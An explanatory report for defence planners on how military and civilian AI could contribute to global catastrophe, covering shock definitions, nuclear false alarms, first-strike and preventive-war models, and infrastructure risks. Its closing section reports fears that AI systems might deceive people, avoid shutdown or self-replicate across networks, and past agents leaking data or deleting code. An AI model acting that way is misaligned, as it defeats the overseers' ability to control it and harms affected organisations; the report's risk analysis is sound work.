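# AI-driven military and societal shocks in global catastrophic risk foresight for defence planners

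## What defence planners mean by shocks, foresight and global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk foresight is the study, for planning purposes, of events that could seriously harm civilisation worldwide. Defence ministries take part because they buy equipment and train forces for decades ahead, and one sudden event can make those plans obsolete. For a long time the field mainly covered nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Governments have since added artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that perform tasks which normally need human abilities. AI could contribute to a catastrophe through military use, for example by producing a false warning during a nuclear crisis, or through civilian use, if economies or power grids come to depend on systems that then fail. No AI catastrophe has happened, so planners have to work from arguments, official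 assessments, surveys, wargames and smaller incidents.

Defence planners also work with two vocabularies that developed separately. Military planners speak of trends, drivers and shocks, while philosophers and disaster-risk officials speak of global catastrophic and existential risk. An event that is enormous by the standards of one vocabulary can be minor by the standards of the other.

### Trends, drivers and shocks

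*Strategic Trends* (2003), by the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre, was the UK Ministry of Defence's first public study of the long-range future and looked ahead to 2030. It defined the military terms trend, driver and shock. A *trend* is a discernible pattern of change, whether steady, speeding up or slowing down. The study's example was the rising average age of the British population. A *driver* is a factor that causes or directly influences the change, such as better healthcare that lets people live longer. A *shock* is a "high impact, low probability event", such as a collapse of the global financial system that destroys confidence in capitalism.

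The ministry commissioned the study in May 2001. The first workshops opened on 12 September, the day after hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Most of the study projected where current trends would take Britain "if we stay on the road we are currently on". Its shocks came from a separate paper by QinetiQ, a defence research company.

The British definition is hard to apply because "low probability" means little without a period of time. An event with a 2% chance of happening in any one year has about a 45% chance of happening at least once in thirty years. The centre's scale of likelihood does not help much, because "possible" on it covered everything below 66%, including both remote dangers and some that were more likely than not.

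Freier (2008), a retired US Army strategist who had worked on the Pentagon's 2005 defence strategy, shifted the focus of the definition from the event to the institution it affects. *Known Unknowns* defines a *strategic shock* as an event for which a defence establishment has not adequately prepared, and which forces it to rethink what threatens it, where it is vulnerable and how it should respond. In Freier's view, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was a surprise but not a shock, since American forces had long studied and practised for a conventional attack across a border. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock because they pushed counterterrorism, and later counterinsurgency, from the edge of American defence planning to its centre.

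The same event may therefore shock one ministry and only surprise another, and preparation can turn a shock into a surprise. But nobody can confidently call an event a shock until the institution has reacted. Freier conceded that there is no scientific break point between the two.

Freier described two ways shocks arise. Events may reach the dangerous end of a recognised trend, or a dangerous point along it, sooner than anyone expected. Terrorist attacks had been growing deadlier through the 1990s, and American planners had considered ordinary bombings and nuclear terrorism, but the 2001 attacks fell between the two. More rarely, a trend breaks altogether. Freier tentatively cited the sudden collapse of the Soviet Union, though he noted that people dispute how predictable it was.

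Freier also sorted threats by whether anyone intends them. *Threats of purpose* come from an opponent's hostile design. *Threats of context* arise without hostile intent, from circumstances such as an epidemic, a natural disaster, civil violence or the collapse of a large state. He thought threats of context were more dangerous because no single force drives them, governments have less control over their causes, analysts find them harder to track, and the usual instruments of American power do little against them. He supported this judgement with reasoning rather than a count of past shocks. AI could pose either kind of threat. An enemy could use it in an attack, or a widely trusted system could fail in many places at once with no enemy involved.

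Freier was writing in support of work the Pentagon had already begun. The trade news service Inside Defense reported that by late 2008 the Pentagon's policy office had spent more than two years on a "trends and shocks" project under Thomas Mahnken, the deputy assistant secretary of defense for policy planning. Staff considered major changes in climate, a nuclear attack on a Western city, a technological revolution and a market collapse leading to global depression. According to Freier, Pentagon policymakers used "shock" to mean a discontinuity that sharply accelerates a trend or changes its direction.

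*Department of Defense Science and Technology Program*, a briefing by a Pentagon research official, Shaffer (2008), includes slides from the project. One slide lists seven past shocks: the Great Depression, Pearl Harbor, the atomic revolution, Sputnik, the fall of the Soviet Union, the 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. The analysts concluded that, in retrospect, all were products of long-term trends. That conclusion relies heavily on hindsight, since almost any event has a trend behind it once one knows where to look.

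Other slides chart possible shocks over the following fifteen years, including a pandemic, a large-scale cyber attack and a financial crisis. The financial crisis came within months, but one correct entry on a long list is weak evidence of foresight. AI does not appear among the entries. The probability axis is labelled "medium" and "high", whereas the British insist that shocks have a low probability.

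*The Joint Operating Environment*, a 2010 outlook from US Joint Forces Command, still used the terms "trends" and "shocks" after the project had ended. In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, whose seventh edition looks out to 2055, is based on six drivers and 22 trends.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

Neither the British nor the American definition of a shock sets a minimum number of deaths, whereas *global catastrophic risk* is defined by scale. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines it as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The bill as introduced also included the word "destroy", but the enacted text does not. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats"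 from emerging technologies. A separate term, *catastrophic incident*, covers disasters that overwhelm an area or a nation without setting back the world.

The legal definition contains no number. The best-known numerical test comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. As Blong (2021) restates it in *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage is not a global catastrophe, one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage is, and the definition is vague across the thousandfold range in between. *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, a paper for the United Nations disaster-risk office, uses the upper figures as its threshold and counts any disaster above them, provided that the damage is global and humanity can be expected to recover.

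By that test, OA-ICC's *The future of global catastrophic risk events from climate change* (2022) finds only four global catastrophes since 1900: the two world wars, the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 and COVID-19. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, also counts famines and the actions of totalitarian governments. The disagreement is partly about what "global" requires. Under Blong's definition, a catastrophe can qualify even if some region escapes unharmed.

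Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet nobody lists either as a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues infer that the threshold is meant for new and sudden events. In their reading, it seems to exclude slow harm, such as the gradual social and environmental damage from climate change. It also excludes harms that are not measured in deaths or money, including the breakdown of government.

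The Act may have the same gap, because its wording, "events or incidents", suggests something with a date. Willis and colleagues nonetheless read it to include slower forms of worldwide harm, such as the steady spread of AI through critical infrastructure, which might lead to collapse as small damages accumulate. They therefore assess deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes health and control over one's surroundings. This broader reading covers dangers that a count of deaths would miss, but it is much harder to apply because it sets no threshold at which prolonged harm becomes a catastrophe.

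*Existential risk* is the most extreme category. US law limits the term to outcomes that end in human extinction. Bostrom's older, broader definition also includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but not under US law as long as people survived. Estimates of "existential risk from AI" can differ only because they use different definitions.

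*Systemic risk* is the risk that a failure in one part of a set of interdependent systems will spread to the rest, as when one bank's default brings down its lenders. The term describes how harm spreads, whatever its scale, and many systemic failures are far smaller than a global catastrophe. An asteroid's initial damage, by contrast, does not depend on links between systems.

### Forecast, foresight and deep uncertainty

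A *forecast* is a statement, usually with a probability, that a defined event will happen by a given date. "There is a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon will be used in war before 2035" is a forecast that someone can check in 2035. *Foresight* is the structured study of several possible futures to test and improve present plans. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025), written for British officials, names two foresight tools. *Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities. *Scenarios* are accounts of what the future might be like. A scenario that exposes a weakness in a plan is useful even if it never comes true.

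Official guides tend to define foresight by criticising forecasting. The British government's account of the Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* calls traditional forecasting insufficient because it assumes that the world will stay broadly the same. The OECD's *Futures and foresight* similarly objects that forecasts project the future in a straight line. This criticism applies to extending past trends but not to forecasting as a whole, since a forecaster can put a probability on a break in a trend. Usage also varies. *Unfogging the Future*, from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, says that futures work is not prediction but then likens it to forecasting. The 2003 British study combined the two approaches, presenting a broad picture of the future with percentages attached to its verbs.

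The case for foresight is strongest under *deep uncertainty*, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or even the possible outcomes. Rolling a die is uncertain, but not deeply so, because everyone knows the six possible outcomes and their odds. There is no agreed list of outcomes for an AI-enabled catastrophe. Willis and colleagues class AI as deeply uncertain and do not centre their assessment on probabilities.

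Two other terms, *aleatory* and *epistemic* uncertainty, often appear beside it. In common usage, aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the process itself, which remains however much one learns, like the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and research can reduce it. In the RAND study, Willis and colleagues nearly reverse these meanings, applying "aleatory" to what is known or knowable and "epistemic" to what is unknown and unknowable. Astronomers' doubt about an asteroid's path, which better observation can reduce, is epistemic in the common sense and aleatory in theirs.

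They distinguish confidence from probability more carefully than the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre, which had put both on a single scale where a 66–90% chance was "medium confidence". They warn that low confidence in an estimate means only that the estimate could easily change, not that the probability is low. A planner who confuses the two will set aside a danger merely because the evidence about it is poor.

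### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to two real events and two hypothetical ones.

| Case | Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre's shock | Freier's strategic shock | Global catastrophe under the 2022 Act | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| False alarm caught in time | No | Only if it forces a rethink | No, but it is evidence of risk | No |
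| Ten years of steady job loss | No, a trend | Possible at a breaking point | Depends on the reading | Depends on the accounting |

The 2001 attacks remade American defence policy, although they killed fewer people than the lower of Bostrom and Ćirković's two figures. COVID-19 was well over the threshold, with 14.9 million deaths in 2020–21 according to the World Health Organization figure cited by OA-ICC, but the case for calling it a strategic shock under Freier's definition is weak. Armed forces moved supplies and staffed hospitals, but disease did not displace war as their main business. COVID-19 also fits the British definition poorly, because a pandemic of some kind within thirty years was never a remote prospect.

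Suppose next that a warning system reports incoming missiles and an officer correctly decides that the report is false. Nobody dies, so any definition based on damage would count the event as zero. But the Act defines a risk, which exists before any harm does. A near miss can show that the risk was higher than people had thought, so planners who record only disasters lose some of the best evidence available.

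Steady job loss is the hardest of the four to classify. If 50 million workers each lose $20,000 a year for ten years, their lost pay comes to $10 trillion. That may not count as "damage", because output may hold up while the income goes to somebody else. Steady job loss also has no single event that can be dated, so it fits neither the threshold nor the plain words of the Act, though Willis and colleagues' broader reading could include it if the harm were worldwide and severe. In Freier's terms, the decline is a trend with dangerous points along it. A shock would occur if, for example, the lost income suddenly led to the collapse of an important government and the armed forces had never considered that possibility.

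### Why defence ministries plan for shocks that are not military

Freier distinguished *defence-specific* problems, which have a military source and need the armed forces to lead the response, from *defence-relevant* ones, which are mostly non-military but can still disrupt defence plans. The "trends and shocks" project was largely meant for the second kind. An earlier Inside Defense report described its purpose as preparing for shocks with non-military causes.

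The most direct reason is that armed forces have transport, engineers, communications and disciplined people in large numbers, so governments send for them when a disaster exceeds what civil authorities can manage. The Shaffer slides attribute the military's larger role in domestic catastrophes to Hurricane Katrina. Freier went further and imagined widespread violence inside the United States, caused by economic collapse or a public health emergency, that would force the Pentagon to drop most of its commitments abroad to restore order at home.

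A civilian shock can also create a military problem. If a nuclear-armed state falls apart for economic or political reasons, someone has to secure its weapons, perhaps while factions there are ready to use them. And a shock can remove the means or the will to fight. According to the same slides, the Great Depression reinforced American isolationism. Congress drew a similar conclusion in the 2022 Act, which brings the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff into an assessment led by the Department of Homeland Security.

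This does not mean a ministry should prepare for everything. Freier warned that speculation beyond a reasonable point distracts planners and uses up resources, though he admitted that where this point lies is highly subjective. He also quoted the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who observed that hedging is costly and that no organisation can hedge against every contingency.

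## How AI in armed forces could lead to a catastrophic war

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) found that the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons poses a greater danger of global catastrophe than "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack their own targets. The paper examined which military uses of AI could plausibly cause at least one million deaths across several regions of the world. Killer robots are the best-known fear about military AI, and armed forces already have some, but on their own they are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

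AI could contribute to a catastrophe without killing anyone directly, by making a nuclear war more likely. By one estimate, the American war plan of 1962 would have killed about 285 million people in the target countries. A war with only 100 nuclear weapons might cut maize and wheat harvests in the United States and China by 20–40% in the first five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, although some scientists dispute the climate models behind such estimates.

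*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. A government may escalate deliberately because it sees an advantage in striking first. It may also escalate inadvertently, by acting on wrong information, or accidentally, when people and machines fail together and weapons are launched without a proper decision. Maas and colleagues add catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes two states into fighting each other.

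The main arguments concern false warnings, hurried decisions, weaknesses in nuclear forces and their command, and shifts of power that tempt a state to attack while it still can. Each argument combines steps that have been observed with steps based only on reasoning, and none of the sequences they describe has ever occurred in full.

### Cheap autonomous weapons

A state could afford to build an enormous swarm of armed drones. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, supposed that a small lethal drone might cost $100. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the cost, an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compare this with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a single North Korean nuclear warhead.

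The number of drones needed is a bigger obstacle. At the same failure rate, killing a million people would take two million drones. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by the defence analysts Janes that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade, compared with about five million consumer drones sold in 2020. The Janes figure is now badly out of date, because both sides in the Russia–Ukraine war have used cheap attack drones on a far larger scale.

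Even with enough drones, an attacker would have to get millions of short-range machines past any defences to reach their victims. A state that wanted to kill that many people probably already has more destructive weapons, and terrorists would struggle to prepare such an attack unnoticed. Maas and colleagues do not rule out some less-studied possibilities, such as drones that spread biological agents.

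### False alarms and misread intelligence

A war could start if a warning system wrongly reports an attack, the people on duty believe it, and their government retaliates. In 1983, for example, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. No government has ever retaliated because of a false warning.

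AI could make the first two steps more likely. A machine-learning system can fail unpredictably on data unlike its training data, and nobody has examples of a real nuclear missile attack to train it on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adds that analysts often cannot trace how a model reached its output, so they cannot easily question it. People under time pressure also tend to defer to a machine that seems more capable than they are, which is called *automation bias*. Conversely, operators who have seen a system fail may ignore it when it is right.

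How far an officer should trust an alarm depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on how accurate the detector is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack in 1,100 years. The detector never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm in only 1 hour in 100,000. Over 10 million hours there would be, on average, one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms from this nearly perfect detector would signal a real attack. False alarms would come about once in 11 years, so a crew could serve for a long time without seeing one.

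If AI cut the rate of false alarms tenfold, they would occur about once in 114 years, but about 91% of alarms would still be false. A better detector would therefore help mainly by making dangerous moments rarer.

How often an alarm is correct also depends heavily on the political situation. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 10,000 per hour, about 91% of the original detector's alarms are correct. It would be reasonable for an officer to believe every such alarm, but about one in eleven would be false.

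Spare sensors are the strongest protection. If a radar station has the same error rate as the satellites and its errors are independent of theirs, both will give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. In peacetime, a double alarm would then mean an attack about 99.9% of the time, and a single unconfirmed alarm would almost certainly be false. But if just 1 in 100 satellite false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radar, a double alarm means an attack only half the time. Two sensors that pass their data through the same AI model could easily share errors like this.

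Human operators are another check on errors, as Petrov was, but the Federation warns that those who leave analysis to a machine may lose the skill to notice its mistakes.

Ordinary intelligence can also mislead governments. If one country's system malfunctions, its rival may interpret the result as a deliberate signal. A third party might also use AI to fabricate evidence of hostile preparations. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), however, Sarah Kreps expects that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Kreps thinks the danger lies in the uncertain period before it arrives.

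### Decisions too fast to check

A force that detects, decides and fires sooner than its enemy has an advantage in battle. Each side therefore has a reason to buy faster systems and to hand more decisions to junior officers or to software. In a crisis, a leader may fear that taking time to verify a report will let the enemy strike first. If the leader attacks on a false report, the strike may land before anyone discovers the error, and a government may then refuse to back down for fear of looking weak. The Federation of American Scientists considers this loss of decision time the most significant way AI affects stability between nuclear powers.

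The early steps in this chain are already happening. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, reports that several countries conduct military operations with AI *decision-support systems*, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. The later steps remain conjecture. No crisis between nuclear powers has escalated out of control because their software ran too fast, and the evidence on how language models handle such crises comes from simulations.

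Faster analysis can also give people more time. A missile's flight time does not depend on the defender's software, so if analysis takes one minute instead of ten, leaders gain nine minutes to think. Whether they benefit depends on their procedures and on how well their weapons would survive an attack. A government whose missile submarines are hidden at sea can wait for proof of an attack, while one that expects to lose its missiles in the first strike may feel it has to launch on a warning.

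Slow military adoption of AI may limit the danger for a time. Maas and colleagues (2023) expected many early uses to be in areas such as logistics and maintenance. Commercial AI products often do not meet military requirements, and well-publicised failures make commanders cautious. Garcia's account suggests that this argument has weakened for conventional war. It still partly holds for nuclear weapons, where governments have been more reluctant to hand decisions over to AI.

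### AI in and around nuclear command

*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) consists of the satellites, radars, command posts, communication links and people that a government uses to detect an attack, order a nuclear strike and prevent an unauthorised one.

The most direct danger would come from letting software order a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union partly did this in the late Cold War with Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand". Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, the system would launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators remained in the chain.

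Maas and colleagues find little interest among today's nuclear powers in fully automating nuclear launch. Senior American defence officials have promised that a human will always take part in the decision, and Chinese military AI programmes do not appear to focus on automatic launch. Full automation also faces a technical barrier, because developers lack enough reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train a system to recognise them.

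Keeping a human in the loop does not remove the risk, because the person who approves a strike may be relying on intelligence that one AI system selected and a target list that another generated. Promises to keep humans in the loop are also hard to enforce. Garcia notes that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, under way since 2017, have produced no binding agreement. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, but it carries no penalties.

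AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it is not part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 depends on electricity grids, intelligence databases and transport, and a failure in any of them could spread to it. Attackers could also use AI to break into command networks. A government that found an intruder could not quickly tell who had sent it or why. If the network served both conventional and nuclear forces, the government might conclude that an attempt to disarm it had begun. A conventional strike on a shared command post could create the same impression. Cyberattacks on military and civilian networks are common, but the idea that an intrusion could lead to a nuclear launch is conjecture.

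Backups and isolation from outside networks reduce these risks. Yet Maas and colleagues warn that extra safeguards can increase the overall danger, because each one makes the system more complicated and harder to understand. This idea comes from *normal accident theory*, which holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another inevitably have accidents.

### Tracking an enemy's nuclear forces

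Nuclear deterrence relies on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after an attack. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them on trucks. Better sensors, cheap underwater drones and AI that combines their data could make these weapons easier to find. A state that believed it could destroy them all might be tempted to attack, and its rival, fearing this, might fire first.

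*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) works out when such a first-strike advantage makes a stable peace impossible. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. A wins a war with probability *f* if it strikes first and *s* if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is larger than *f* minus A's cost of war. B will keep the peace only if A's share is smaller than *s* plus B's cost of war. If *f* − *s* is greater than the two costs combined, no division can satisfy both.

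In an invented example, each side would lose 0.15 by fighting over a stake worth 1. If A wins 60% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when B does, both sides prefer peace at any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55. If better tracking on both sides changes those chances to 80% and 30%, A needs at least 0.65 but B will concede no more than 0.45, so no peaceful division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that real first-strike advantages are often this extreme, even in 1914. He thought they more often make other disputes harder to settle, by narrowing the range of agreements that both sides would keep.

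Nuclear forces are also very hard to destroy completely. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of 20 submarines or mobile launchers, and each attempt is independent. The chance of destroying all 20 is only 12%. Even at 99% each, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives, and one missile submarine can destroy many cities. The assumption of independence favours the defender, because one breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once, though a mistake by the attacker could also ruin the whole strike.

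In a later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A disarming strike would be a unique event that nobody could test in advance, and an enormous number of things would have to go right. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering a weapon, including smuggling one into the attacker's cities. Fearon also objected to arguments that credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against such a machine.

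I find the physical case persuasive for now, but governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike would never work. Maas and colleagues give the example of underwater drones that only watch a rival's submarines but might look like scouts for a first strike. Fearon accepts that if AI weakened confidence in retaliation, states would build more and different weapons to restore it, which would bring its own dangers.

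### When a rival is about to become stronger

A *pre-emptive* attacker wants the advantage of striking first, whereas a *preventive* attacker fears a change in the balance of power and would rather fight now than accept the bargains its rival will impose later. Several recent writers believe that AGI could make preventive attacks unusually tempting.

In the model of preventive war in Fearon's 1995 article, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each period counts for *d* times as much as the one before, where *d* is a discount factor below 1, so having all of it for ever is worth 1/(1 − *d*). The declining state would win a war with probability *p* now but only *q* from the next period onwards. War reduces its payoff by *c*, and the winner decides the division permanently.

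By fighting now, the declining state can expect *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is everything in the first period, which is worth 1. From then on the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, and so leave the declining state with no more than it could expect from fighting at that point. The declining state attacks if

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*(*q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*)

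The table uses illustrative numbers, with *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.9.

| Later chance of winning (*q*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 2.8 | Attack |
| 0.55 | 1 | 5 | 5.05 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

When the cost of war is low, a small expected drop in the declining state's chance of winning is enough to make it attack now. At a cost of 1, it would attack if it expected its chance to fall below about 0.54, only six percentage points below the present one. The third row shows how nuclear weapons might change the decision by greatly raising the cost of war. The declining state cannot lose more than everything in dispute, so its later payoff cannot fall below zero. At any cost above 5, which is half the value of having everything for ever, it would therefore wait however weak it expected to become. This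 may not hold if leaders expect their country's destruction, which they could regard as far worse than losing everything in dispute.

Under the model's strong assumptions, each state is a single rational actor, indifferent to risk, and both agree on the odds of victory. They can divide the prize in any proportion, although Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes present the same underlying problem. No outside power can enforce a deal, so the rising state cannot bind itself to stay moderate once it is stronger. War can therefore break out even when both sides understand each other perfectly. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects to be invaded.

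There is some historical evidence for this. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of a wider war partly because they feared Russia's growing power. But Fearon did not think this fear alone caused the war, since the Germans still hoped Russia would back down.

The disputed step in this argument is whether AI could shift power so far and so quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says it is not at all clear that AI could give a state a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, puts the chance above 50% if one country alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The figure is a personal judgement, and Fearon's later chapter gives good reasons to doubt it.

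Doubt about the technology makes preventive war less attractive. If the declining state in the first row of the table thinks there is only a 15% chance that its odds will fall to 0.3, and otherwise expects no change, waiting is worth about 5.1, so it waits. At 20%, waiting is worth just under 5, so it attacks. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Reassurance only has to keep the rival's estimate of the danger below the level at which it would attack.

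In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what makes such an attack likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that the danger is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues among the writers who consider preventive war least likely.

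Secrecy makes the problem worse in a way the model does not include. According to the LessWrong essay, satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms are running inside it. Two governments may therefore disagree about their chances and misjudge each other. More openness would often help, but it could also alarm a rival that learns how far behind it is.

Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in promises of restraint. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly more powerful, and even a sincere promise may not last because leaders and their aims change. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about measures that would make it difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival, but some of these depend on technology that does not yet exist.

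### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of preventive action as a deterrent. They call this "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), deliberately echoing mutually assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, according to the summary in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

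Sabotage is attractive because a state might lose far less by it than by going to war. In Fearon's model, however, states are more tempted to attack when they expect to lose less, and the target may retaliate and turn a limited operation into a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the proposal, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a conflict. It also finds no obvious point at which an attack should begin. Unlike a missile launch, which is a definite event, AI capabilities improve gradually and largely out of sight. A state might also hope to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it, and the threat of sabotage would then give it a reason to hurry.

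Verification could reduce the need for such threats. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that governments account for advanced AI chips and check how their owners use them. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could in principle estimate how much computing power is unaccounted for. Brundage also wants AI to help with the checking. Inspectors could not monitor every small system. Past arms control agreements also took years to negotiate, so verification would do little in a crisis that came soon.

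Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose instead to make the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If data centres and their supporting infrastructure could survive an attack and recover, a rival would gain less by attacking them. In Fearon's terms, this would lower *p*, the attacker's present chance of success, without requiring either side to trust the other's promises.

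## How AI could cause shocks in economies, infrastructure and government

AI could overturn defence plans even if no armed force used it, because armed forces depend on civilian power, money, workers and political authority. A cyberattack could black out a region within hours. A slow loss of skilled officials might go unnoticed for years, until an emergency that nobody knew how to handle.

### Structural risk and risk pathways

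Analysts used to divide the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone intends harm, and accidents, in which a system fails. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* that some dangers fit neither category, such as AI's effect on nuclear deterrence. They recommended also studying how AI and the institutions around it affect each other.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls such dangers *structural risks* and sorts them by how they arise. Some begin with pressures that existed before the AI system, as when a company releases an untested model because its rivals are catching up. Others begin with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms push users towards more extreme politics. A third group are feedback loops. In Kilian's example, China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, which increased American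 distrust. The United States then restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China responded by speeding up its own chip production. Kilian says that trust, power and incentives drive these risks at every level, from individuals to states.

Kilian admits that it is often unclear which cause came first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural harm more narrowly, as harm that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or making one AI system safer. The harm caused by Kilian's hurried company would not count as structural under that definition if the company could have avoided it by waiting. A ministry could not remove a structural risk in this narrower sense by deterring a single enemy or switching off a single machine.

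Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses *risk pathway models* to trace step by step how AI could lead to harm. Each model starts with a hazard, such as AI that could help someone make a biological weapon, and follows it to an event, such as the weapon's release, and then to the consequences. Laying out the steps shows where somebody could intervene. But each model covers only one scenario and has no probabilities, so it can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

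### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, AI reduces the time, money and expertise an attacker needs to find and exploit a weakness in a network. An attack that shuts down a power company, bank or telephone network can also stop other organisations that depend on it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects some failures of this kind to happen without an attacker. Jackson applies normal accident theory to AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) because they can behave unpredictably and act very quickly.

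The armed forces become involved when companies cannot restore service alone, or when the failure cuts off bases, ports or weapons factories. An adversary might also choose that moment to act elsewhere. Engineers can limit the spread if they can separate networks, operate the controls by hand and install spare equipment. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments favour those uses.

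Biological weapons were a central concern at a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry representatives in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants feared AI could let people do work that once required extensive technical training. An outbreak might spread before doctors recognised it as an attack. Hospitals would ask for military medics and transport just as soldiers and sailors, who live close together, were falling ill. The government would also have to decide, perhaps on poor evidence, whether a foreign state was responsible.

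Researchers disagree about how much AI helps people carry out biological attacks. Chin cites one review that found no good evidence that public language models significantly increased the risk, and another study in which recent models could give a motivated attacker significant guidance. An attacker with that guidance would still have to produce the agent and release it. Developers can restrict what their models will help with, and governments can improve disease surveillance and medical stocks, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

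### AI systems outside human control

An ordinary business decision could trigger a loss of control, such as a company giving an AI system a long task, wide access to its networks and little supervision. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting warned that such a system might deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helped it reach its goals. Kilian describes an agent that copies itself across the internet like a computer worm but adapts as it spreads. Such an agent would become a defence matter if it disrupted military networks, or if a foreign government mistook its activity for an attack.

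Jackson lists small failures that have already happened, in which AI agents leaked confidential information or deleted companies' code. It is much less clear how such failures could lead to human extinction. Chin illustrates a sudden AI takeover with a fictional story and observes that writers on the subject seldom describe the physical steps. They argue instead that disaster is the default result of building a superintelligence.

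If they are right, safeguards have to be in place before the system exists. Chin suggests halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Operators of a less capable system could limit its access, record its actions and cut off its computers.

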